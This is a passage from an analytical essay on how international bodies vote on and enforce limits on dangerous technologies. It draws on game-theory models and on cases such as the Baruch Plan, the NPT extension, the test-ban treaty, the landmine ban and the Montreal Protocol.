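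His rule protects those who fear a technology, because a failed vote leaves its use unchanged. The CCW's consensus rule has the opposite effect, because without consensus, autonomous weapons face no new limits. A high threshold for agreement can therefore lead to more caution or less, depending on whether states need agreement to use a technology or to restrict it.

A ratio of three to one may be far too low for the technologies in this field. If wrongly allowing something would be 99 times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, permission should require 99% support, which would let about 1% of votes block it. A later vote to scale back would not help if a single release could not be undone. Weitzman's model suits spraying, which states could scale down, much better than a self-replicating mirror organism.

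### When nobody can enforce the result

Buchanan and Tullock had in mind citizens under a government, and Weitzman gave his assembly an executive that could impose penalties. States usually have neither above them. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) asked which voting rule can be sustained when each government obeys only if doing so is in its interest.

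In the model, countries vote repeatedly on whether to take some joint action. The action works only if every country takes part, in which case each receives a benefit *B*. Taking part costs a country either a low amount *L*, which is less than *B*, or a high amount *H*, which is more than *B*. Countries with low costs favour the action and the others oppose it. No country knows in advance whether its cost will be low or high in the next vote.

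If someone could enforce the result, the group should act whenever the total benefit exceeds the total cost. That means at least a share (*H* − *B*)/(*H* − *L*) of the members must be in favour. For example, the share is two thirds when *B* = 1, *L* = 0.5 and *H* = 2.

Without enforcement, an outvoted country compares two amounts. By refusing to take part it saves *H* − *B* now. But the others then stop cooperating, and it loses the value of all future rounds. Let *U* be the average value of one round to a member under the voting rule, and let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. The future rounds are worth δ*U* + δ²*U* + δ³*U* and so on, which adds up to δ*U*/(1 − δ). The outvoted country complies only if

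*H* − *B* ≤ δ*U*/(1 − δ)

A government will comply with the vote only if it would gain no more by defying it than it would lose when cooperation ends. In the example, defiance saves 1 and each round of cooperation is worth 0.2, so δ must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. A government's δ may well be lower than that if it expects to lose office soon or belongs to a body that seldom decides anything.

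If the condition fails, the best rule that can last is unanimity, under which no state has to act against its own interest. Requiring a larger supermajority does not help, as Maggi and Morelli explained in a 2003 draft. Raising the threshold from two thirds to 90% means states are outvoted less often, but a state that is outvoted is just as tempted to defect.

The draft's other results fit the experience of many organisations. Majority rule is easier to sustain where members have similar interests, because their cooperation is worth more to them. Payments from winners to losers also help, but they cannot sustain majority rule when governments care too little about the future.

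The model assumes that all members start out alike, which is badly wrong for a technology that only a few of them have. Maggi and Morelli expected that with unequal members, the best lasting rule would sometimes give a veto only to the powerful, because they have less to lose if the organisation breaks up. This was an intuition they did not prove, but the UN Charter of 1945 made a similar arrangement, giving five countries a permanent veto in the Security Council.

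### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to remove that veto for nuclear weapons a year later, when it was the only country that had them. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

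In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Under the Charter, any of the five permanent members could have blocked it, so Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that there would be little time to act, since a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

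Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that kept the veto. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Both sides cared about the order of the steps. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little early on and could pull out partway, which they call a hidden American veto.

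Even friendly governments disliked Baruch's hurry to force a vote. By mid-December only Australia and Brazil still supported voting immediately, according to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*. But on 30 December the commission approved a report containing his main proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home that Gromyko had said the treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter.

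The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan got no further. In November 1948 the General Assembly endorsed the commission's majority plan anyway, by 40 to 6, according to a chronology in the archive of the human rights group ICAAD. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The UN General Assembly's *International control of atomic energy* (1950) records another win for the majority, by 47 to 5, sixteen months after the test.

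A different voting rule probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Gromyko also thought Stalin understood that Truman would keep the American weapons. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, both governments expected to gain a great deal from having the bomb and very little from future cooperation, so no majority rule could have made them comply.

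Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto over punishment "probably strategically worthless", because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which any country could make without a vote. This seems right about enforcement, but the Soviet government had a wider objection to majority rule. It complained that the United States would control the new authority through "the voting majority on which they could always count", according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. Soviet diplomats had some grounds for this complaint, having lost by ten votes to none.

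### Extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1995 a majority of the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could have decided by vote how long the treaty would last, but they chose not to hold one. The treaty, in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids them to its other parties. Article X(2) required a conference to decide after 25 years whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision needed a majority of all the parties, which was 90 of 178.

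The five nuclear powers and their allies wanted an indefinite extension. Many non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, worried that this would make the five powers' privilege permanent and remove the best means of pressing them to disarm. Canada had gathered more than a hundred sponsors for indefinite extension, enough to win a vote.

The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, instead assembled a package:

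- A decision to strengthen the treaty's reviews, with a conference every five years and preparatory meetings that would discuss substance as well as procedure.
- A decision on principles and objectives, including a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending the production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.
- The decision to extend the treaty indefinitely.
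- A separate resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which answered Arab concerns about Israel's arsenal.

On 11 May Dhanapala told the meeting that a majority clearly supported extension and that a vote was therefore unnecessary. According to the verbatim record of the United Nations (1995), he asked for objections to the three decisions, and the conference adopted them. Rauf and Johnson count 174 participating states.

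Without the side decisions, perhaps a third of the parties would have refused to agree, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The Middle East resolution mattered most to fourteen Arab states, and UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference Adopts Resolution Middle East* notes that they still describe it as their reason for agreeing. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* argues that extension without a vote would have been impossible if the conference had not addressed the Middle East.

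A majority that has enough votes to win still has a good reason to make concessions to the minority if it will need something from them afterwards. Any party may leave the NPT on three months' notice, and the treaty works only if states without nuclear weapons keep choosing not to build them. A 110-to-60 vote would have legally extended the treaty, but the 60 governments that voted against the extension would have been less committed to it. The package resembles the payments in Maggi and Morelli's model, except that the winners promised future policies instead of money.

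Those promises were hard to enforce. Rauf and Johnson describe the decisions as "interlinked but not conditional", so the extension would stand even if the nuclear powers did nothing else. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no such zone. Non-nuclear states had immediately given up their strongest bargaining tool in return for commitments that others would carry out later, and disputes over those commitments have disrupted several review conferences since. A series of fixed extensions would have kept pressure on the nuclear powers, but with the risk that the treaty would one day lapse.

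### Contested votes on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its parties to vote on matters of substance when consensus fails. The parties, who meet in The Hague as the conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), must first try to agree. If they cannot, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and looks for a compromise. If they still disagree, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide the matter.

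The parties seldom used this rule for important decisions until the war in Syria. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had been identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks there. Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW in The Hague, where Russia has one vote and no veto.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Share of votes cast |
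|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | The OPCW may identify who used chemical weapons in Syria | 82 | 24 | 77% |
| November 2018 | A budget that includes money for this work | 99 | 27 | 79% |
| April 2021 | Syria loses its vote and its right to hold office in the OPCW | 87 | 15 | 85% |
| December 2021 | Spraying nerve-acting drugs as aerosols for law enforcement is inconsistent with the convention | 85 | 10 | 89% |

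The shares look so large partly because they leave out abstentions. In April 2021, 34 states abstained and many others did not vote, so the 87 in favour made up only 45% of the convention's 193 parties.

Russia called the 2018 decision unlawful, arguing that only the Security Council could grant such powers. In November 2018 it joined China in proposing a group of experts to review the matter, but the proposal lost by 82 votes to 30. Russia never accepted the new team's findings. Syria refused to let the investigators in, so they worked from samples, interviews and satellite images. In April 2020 they concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. Syria then ignored a deadline to declare the weapons involved, which led to its suspension.

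Neither country left the convention. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council for the first time. The votes had produced an official finding of responsibility, but Syria continued to resist, and inspectors got the access they wanted only after rebels overthrew its government in December 2024 and the new authorities invited them in.

### What a majority can do by itself

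The OPCW's majority succeeded when it could carry out a decision with its own money and staff, such as hiring investigators and publishing what they found, but it could not make Syria open a military base. Under the Baruch Plan, almost every important step needed access to Soviet mines, factories or laboratories, so a majority of ten to nothing could do very little without Soviet help.

When the outvoted states are the ones able to develop the technology, the majority usually lacks a good way to punish them. Expulsion does little harm to a state that can proceed alone, and it removes the inspectors who might have watched that state. Economic sanctions can hurt, but large economies are hard to sanction, and military threats could cause the kind of war that the treaty was meant to prevent. A lost vote may still embarrass a government or strengthen its critics at home, but that is a weak safeguard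 against a technology that could kill most people.

Maggi and Morelli found that when some issues carry much higher stakes than others, the best lasting arrangement can be to require unanimity on the sensitive issues and a majority on the rest. European Union members, for example, decide most questions by majority but keep a veto over foreign policy. A conference on a dangerous technology could likewise vote on its agenda, budget, scientific investigations and negotiating mandates, but seek the capable states' consent for limits that only they can carry out.

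## Going ahead without the objectors

When objectors block agreement in one forum, the majority can try another, because no conference has exclusive authority over its subject. Governments that fail to reach consensus in Geneva may adopt the same text by vote in New York, or negotiate a different one in a country willing to host them. The objectors can then no longer veto the text, but the treaty binds them only if they join it.

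When the majority goes ahead without the objectors, who often know the technology best, it can no longer trade concessions with them and has little hope of inspecting their laboratories or arsenals. Whether going ahead is still worthwhile depends partly on how many states the treaty needs, and which ones.

### Taking a finished text to the General Assembly

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it from January 1994 to August 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that decides by consensus. India rejected the final draft, which contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament, and also stopped the conference from sending the text to the United Nations in New York. Richard Butler, the Australian ambassador, thought that blocking the text from being sent went beyond India's right to disagree, according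 to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by Australian Ambassador* (1996).

Butler got around the block by taking the treaty to the General Assembly, which had declared in December 1995 that it was ready to consider it before its next session. India had joined that decision. The United Nations' *General Assembly Would Adopt Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) records that Australia attached a text identical to the Geneva draft to a letter and asked the Assembly to adopt it, with 126 states as sponsors. The resolution needed only a simple majority. It passed on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions and 19 members not voting, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

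A journalist had asked Butler whether the treaty would bind states as firmly as one adopted by consensus in Geneva. "Absolutely", he replied, since the Assembly would have had to adopt the text in any case. He opposed any amendments, because reopening such a "finely balanced" text might destroy it. But leaving the text unamended meant keeping a clause under which the treaty could not enter into force until India and 43 other named states had ratified it. India could therefore still prevent the treaty from taking legal effect, even though the vote had ended its control over the text.

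The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, was adopted the same way in 2013. The United States had made consensus a condition of taking part, and the draft included much of what it wanted, such as lighter rules for ammunition. On 28 March, at the end of the final UN conference, Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Mexico's delegate argued that the conference could adopt the text anyway because the UN had no agreed definition of consensus. Russia disagreed, and the president of the conference, Peter Woolcott of Australia, did not declare the treaty adopted. Five days later the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

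China, India and Russia, all large buyers or sellers of weapons, were among the states that abstained. The treaty entered into force in December 2014, after 50 ratifications, and China joined in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and in 2019 announced that it did not intend to. It had also signed the test ban treaty without ratifying it. When a majority adopts a text that has already been negotiated, it also accepts the concessions in it, including those made to states that then stay out.

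### Starting again with the willing

The landmine ban began after talks failed in the CCW, the treaty that later hosted the talks on autonomous weapons. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, recall "widespread dismay" when a review conference closed in May 1996 without effective rules. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

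The countries that supported a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines opted in. Representatives of 154 countries came to a meeting in Brussels in June 1997, and 97 governments signed a declaration calling for negotiations on an Austrian draft, according to a history on the legal site lagen.nu. Anyone who came to the negotiations in Oslo that September therefore knew what the treaty was supposed to do. The rules of procedure allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. Delegates had adopted these rules by consensus, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*.

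The United States took part and tried to soften the draft with a nine-year grace period and an exemption for Korea, where its forces relied on mines (Cornwell, 1997, *Landmine treaty leaves US out in cold*). African states made up about a third of the participants, and some were heavily mined. The Acronym Institute noted that by voting together they could deny any concession to Washington the two-thirds majority it needed. A supermajority rule usually protects a reluctant minority, but in Oslo it protected the strict draft from amendment, because such a rule gives a considerable advantage to whoever writes the starting text.

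The conference adopted the ban on 18 September without a vote. The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines* reported that 89 nations took part and adopted the text by acclamation. China, India and Russia did not attend, according to RFE/RL (1997). In December, 122 governments signed the treaty. By August 2025 it had 162 ratifications and accessions, though several European states have since withdrawn.

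Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons copied parts of this method. After three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, the General Assembly voted in December 2016, by 113 to 35 with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did nearly all of their allies. On 7 July 2017 the negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member present, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It entered into force in January 2021, after 50 states had ratified it.

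| Treaty | Where talks were blocked | How states adopted it | Notable objectors or absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | Conference on Disarmament | General Assembly, 158 to 3, 5 abstaining | India against, North Korea not voting |
| Landmine ban (1997) | CCW | Oslo conference, by acclamation | China, India and Russia absent, United States opposed |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | UN conference under a consensus rule | General Assembly, 154 to 3, 23 abstaining | Iran, North Korea and Syria against |
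| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Conference on Disarmament and NPT reviews | New York conference, 122 to 1, 1 abstaining | All nine nuclear-armed states absent |

The parties to the TPNW held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and called on all other states to join the treaty, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The parties agreed to set up a voluntary mechanism for helping victims of nuclear use and testing, but not on how to fund such help in the long run.

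In *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, Melissa Parke (2026) counts 101 states that have signed or joined the treaty. She heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which lobbied for it. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, divides the total into 75 parties and 26 signatories that have yet to ratify, and adds that 46 other states attended as observers. The parties made a 15-member scientific advisory group permanent. Their next meeting is due in November 2028.

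Consensus was fairly easy to reach in New York because the governments most likely to object were not parties. The 75 parties can set up funds, advise one another and draft procedures for dismantling warheads, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Their best hope of influencing the nine nuclear-armed states is to make the weapons less respectable to voters, allied governments and banks. None of the nine has joined so far, and the parties expressed alarm in their declaration at growing reliance on deterrence.

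### Where an autonomous weapons treaty could go

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now face the same choice, because the CCW's November 2026 conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, without deciding its legal status. Løvold concluded that states serious about such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

The General Assembly could convene a conference to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and let it decide by vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. In December 2024, the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on these weapons in New York. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres has already urged states to negotiate a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Alternatively, a willing government could host a conference outside the UN. Austria's foreign minister,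 Beate Meinl-Reisinger, offered in September to work with "all states willing to move from deliberation to negotiation", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Either forum could start from the text that the CCW's expert group has produced. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in September that the group's report was "not the ceiling, it is the floor". But the text contains compromises with Russia and the United States, and supporters have less reason to keep those compromises if neither country will join the new treaty. A government that still hopes to bring the two countries in later may want to keep them.

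Supporters could also continue talks in Geneva until the mandate runs out in 2028 while preparing a second process. This would keep some contact with the countries that are building the weapons, and the prospect of a stricter treaty elsewhere might make those countries more willing to compromise. It might equally give them an excuse to stop negotiating, and small foreign ministries would struggle to staff two sets of talks.

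### How many states will stay in

The willing states can go ahead without the objectors, but not all of them would necessarily remain in a treaty that nobody can enforce from outside. The economist Scott Barrett modelled how many would, beginning with *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). His 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* includes a simple version of the model.

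Each of *N* identical states can practise restraint or not. A state that does so loses *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. A state acting alone would not practise restraint, because *b* is smaller than *c*. If all of them did, each would gain *Nb* − *c*, which is positive. States first decide whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself.

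If *k* states sign and practise restraint, each of them receives *kb* and pays *c*. Restraint is therefore worthwhile for the group only if

*kb* ≥ *c*, which means *k* ≥ *c*/*b*

If a group is larger than it needs to be, a signatory gains by leaving, because the others continue without it and it saves *c* while losing only *b*. If the group is only just large enough, one departure makes restraint a net loss for the rest, so they stop too and the leaver ends up with nothing. The stable group size is therefore the smallest whole number at or above *c*/*b*.

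With ten states, *c* = 5 and *b* = 2, *c*/*b* is 2.5 and three states sign. Each signatory receives 3 × 2 = 6 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 1. The seven outsiders gain 6 each without giving up anything. A fourth state would gain 3 by signing, but it already gains 6 as an outsider, so it stays out. If all ten practised restraint, each would gain 10 × 2 − 5 = 15, but any one could leave and gain 18 if the other nine continued.

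The next table keeps *c* at 5 and varies the benefit.

| Benefit *b* | States that sign | Gain to each signatory | Gain to each outsider | Gain to each if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 35 |

In the model, the number of states that sign falls from nearly all when cooperation brings little benefit to only two when it brings the most. When the benefit is large, even a small group finds restraint worthwhile, so the other states can stay out. The model therefore gives a reason to be suspicious of long lists of signatories. Almost all of the 75 parties to the TPNW had promised decades earlier, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to acquire nuclear weapons, so joining required little more of them.

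Several of the assumptions are pessimistic. The states in the model decide once, on one subject, whereas the governments in Maggi and Morelli's model could lose many future rounds of cooperation. Real treaties can also penalise outsiders. In the example, a state that leaves the full group of ten gains *c* − *b* = 3, so a penalty of more than 3 would keep it in. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and Barrett considers this one of the main reasons nearly every country joined. It is much harder to penalise a country this way if it makes everything it needs at home.

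States also have different reasons to join. A country whose fields are full of mines may benefit from a ban even if few others join, and some governments want to be seen doing the right thing. The model is better at explaining why the states with the most to give up stay away than why those with little to lose are enthusiastic.

### When everyone can see the threshold

In the model so far, each additional state that holds back does a little more good. Some dangers may instead have a threshold beyond which a catastrophe follows, and if everyone knows where that threshold lies, the incentives change.

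Suppose the same ten states will each lose 100 in a catastrophe unless at least eight of them hold back. If seven have already committed, the eighth gives up 5 by joining but receives the usual benefit of 2 and avoids losing 100, so it will join. None of the eight wants to leave, because leaving would cause the catastrophe. But a state that held back alone would give up 5 and suffer the catastrophe anyway. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one with eight states holding back and one with none.

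Economists call this a coordination problem. Each state will do its part if it expects enough others to do theirs, much as drivers will keep to the left if everyone else does. A treaty can work here without enforcement if it settles which states will act and convinces them that the others will too. A public conference is quite good at that.

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested the idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Students played in groups of ten for real money. Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 each, ten worth €1 each, and a separate fund of €20. Every chip contributed earned each member €0.05, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but the pledges were not binding.

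When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, each could give 15 and finish with €32.50. If nobody gave anything, each would finish with €16. Once the others had given a total of 135 chips, a player who gave 14 instead of 15 would save at most €1 and lose more than €15. In other groups, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain.

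Groups usually reached the threshold when they knew what it was, even if they did not know how large the loss would be. When they did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. Players still proposed collective goals but did not contribute enough to meet them. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this with governments that agree on a limit for global warming and then act as if they could not see the danger.

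A short calculation explains the collapse. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *w* chips wide. Within that range, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*. An expensive chip is then worth contributing, from the player's own point of view, only if

15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1

which requires *w* to be no more than about 15.8. With a range of 100, the chip costs the player €1 and returns only €0.20. The whole group would gain €2 from it, so all ten would do better if everyone gave, but each player has a reason to leave it to the others. The uncertainty has brought back the original problem.

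In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), the two economists narrowed the range in steps to 145–155 chips. The formula puts that range on the favourable side of the line and 140–160 on the other. Behaviour differed sharply between the two sides. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when uncertainty was small, but were virtually certain to cross the threshold when it was larger.

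This suggests that better science may not gradually produce agreement. In this game, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would make the danger much better understood but still leave each player with a reason to hold back. However, the students played for small sums, with equal resources and no way to punish one another. Governments also negotiate for years and can watch what others do. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how much uncertainty governments can face and still reach agreement.

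For most of these technologies, nobody knows even roughly where the threshold is, such as how much sulphate spraying would disrupt the monsoon, or which AI system would be the first that its makers could not control. Some dangers may have no threshold for the total amount, because a single release would be enough.

### When one state is enough

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett separates problems that depend on everyone's total effort from those that depend on the weakest participant. Landmines are mostly a problem of total effort. A mine that Mozambique clears cannot injure anyone, whatever India does, so the Oslo treaty could do a lot of good without the largest armies taking part. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant. Until Somalia stopped the last natural outbreak in 1977, every other country had to keep guarding against the disease.

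One laboratory in one country could cause the harm from an engineered germ or a mirror organism, as with smallpox, and perhaps from an AI system that escaped control. The number of countries in a treaty therefore matters very little on its own. A hundred states that cannot build the technology add nothing directly to safety by promising not to build it. They may still matter if they supply essential parts, could host a laboratory that had moved to avoid the rules, or might become able to build the technology later.

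A treaty can be useful even if one capable state stays out. Suppose that five states can develop something dangerous and that each, if unrestrained, has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If four of them join a treaty and keep to it perfectly, only the fifth state's 10% risk remains, which is still terrible but much lower.

The calculation assumes that the outsider behaves as it would have anyway. It might instead speed up to gain a military or commercial lead while its rivals held back, or slow down because it no longer had anyone to race. The four members might also refuse to be bound while a rival was free. For autonomous weapons, this reluctance is probably the most serious obstacle to leaving the CCW. A treaty among willing states could protect civilians in wars that its members fight, but a government that expects to face Russian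 drones may not accept limits that Russia has rejected.

### The test ban's list of 44

States that fear being bound alone can insist that a treaty take effect only when all the relevant states have joined. The test ban's negotiators did this in Article XIV, under which the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 listed states ratifies it. The listed states were all members of the Conference on Disarmament, took part in its 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with power or research reactors. The list thus covered every state thought capable of testing a bomb, along with many that had no plans to test one.

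In theory, such a clause can solve Barrett's problem. If the ten states in his model agree that none will hold back until all ten have signed, a state that refuses to sign no longer gets 18, because the other nine won't hold back either. It gets zero, compared with 15 if all ten sign.

This works only if every state on the list prefers the treaty to no treaty and the others are really prepared to go without it if one refuses. The test ban met neither condition. India regarded the treaty as a loss and said so before the vote. The large nuclear powers stopped testing anyway, so a country that stays out gets most of the ban's benefits while keeping the right to test.

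Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) lists the clause among the main disputes of the summer of 1996, because critics thought it could endanger the treaty itself. Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt pressed hardest for the list, according to Johnson's *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* (2018). Of those four, only Britain has a ratification in place today. After the vote, a journalist asked Butler whether the clause had doomed the treaty. He replied that this was the start of a process and that a norm against testing now existed, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Australia* (1996).

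Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it on 7 July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but Tonga is not on the list. Nine states that are on it are missing:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
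- Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

Seven of the nine voted for the treaty in 1996. A vote in the Assembly commits a government to very little, and ratification may depend on people who had no part in that vote. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia cited the American failure to ratify as its reason for revoking its own ratification.

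Several of the states that have yet to ratify are waiting for one another. Chinese officials told Johnson in 2012 that China would be ready once American ratification was certain. Indian officials saw no point in reopening their debate until both the United States and China had ratified, and Pakistan had tied its decision to India's. A US Senate vote to ratify might therefore bring in several other countries, but until that happens they have an excuse to wait.

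Nuclear testing has become rare despite the delay. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Robert Floyd, the treaty organisation's head, told the General Assembly there had been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades. A provisional organisation in Vienna runs a monitoring network that is about 90% complete and detected all of North Korea's tests. The treaty is only partly responsible for the decline, since Russia and the United States had stopped testing before negotiations began. But the 1996 vote backed that pause with a treaty text and a monitoring system, which a deadlock in Geneva would not have done.

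Inspectors cannot go to the site of a suspected explosion until the treaty is in force, so the world lacks the part of the treaty that would matter most in a dispute. This became more worrying late in 2025, when the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing and President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which they deny. Johnson has suggested that the states that have ratified could agree to apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. That would strengthen the rules for those states, but inspectors would still have no access to the American test site in Nevada or the Chinese one at Lop Nor.

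The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an easier condition for entry into force. It required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states, so it took effect in 1970 without France and China, which already had nuclear weapons. Both joined in 1992. If the negotiators had required all five nuclear powers to ratify, the treaty and its inspections might not have taken effect until then.

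## How a conference decision becomes binding law

Nine states keep the test ban treaty out of force by not ratifying it. Ratification is slow because a government can avoid being bound by a new treaty by doing nothing. Some treaties therefore allow a quicker procedure for certain changes, under which a party that does nothing becomes bound.

### Ratifying a treaty or an amendment

After a conference adopts a new treaty or amendment, each government takes it through its own constitutional procedure, usually with no deadline. Even a majority vote at the conference does not bind a state that never ratifies. If consensus fails, the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention can adopt a protocol by a three-quarters vote, but Rioseco notes that the protocol then binds only the states that join it.

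The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preventing and handling pandemics, shows how long a conference decision can take to become binding law. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, adopted it on 20 May 2025. But the negotiators left the hardest question, how countries should share dangerous germs and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them, to an annex. In November 2026 governments were still working on the annex and hoped to have it ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

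### Adjusting the ozone rules

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten their limits on ozone-destroying chemicals without anyone ratifying the change. According to a United Nations notice, they adjusted the limits and also amended the treaty at a meeting in September 1997. The adjustments took effect in June 1998, six months after the notice. The amendment, which required licences for trade in the chemicals, needed twenty ratifications. It took effect in November 1999, and only for the states that had ratified it.

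The process starts with scientific advice. Under Article 6, the parties review their rules at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One panel studies the ozone layer, another the effects of losing it, and a third the technology and cost of substitutes. The third draws many of its members from industry, so it can tell governments whether a replacement coolant works. The panels cannot change the rules, but if they report that a chemical does more damage than expected, or that a safer substitute has become cheap, a party has good grounds to propose an adjustment.

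Article 2(9) sets out what happens next:

1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If every effort fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those present and voting, according to the treaty text on the website of METI, Japan's trade ministry.
4. The UN, which keeps the official text, notifies every party.
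5. Six months after the notice, the adjustment binds all parties, unless the decision sets a different date. The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes this clause.

One set of adjustments, adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995, took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users a lot of influence. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. If 100 developing and 50 developed countries voted, the developing countries could reach two thirds alone, but they would still need 26 of the developed ones. In practice, the parties have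 adopted their adjustments by consensus, though a reluctant government probably bargains differently when it knows the others could outvote it.

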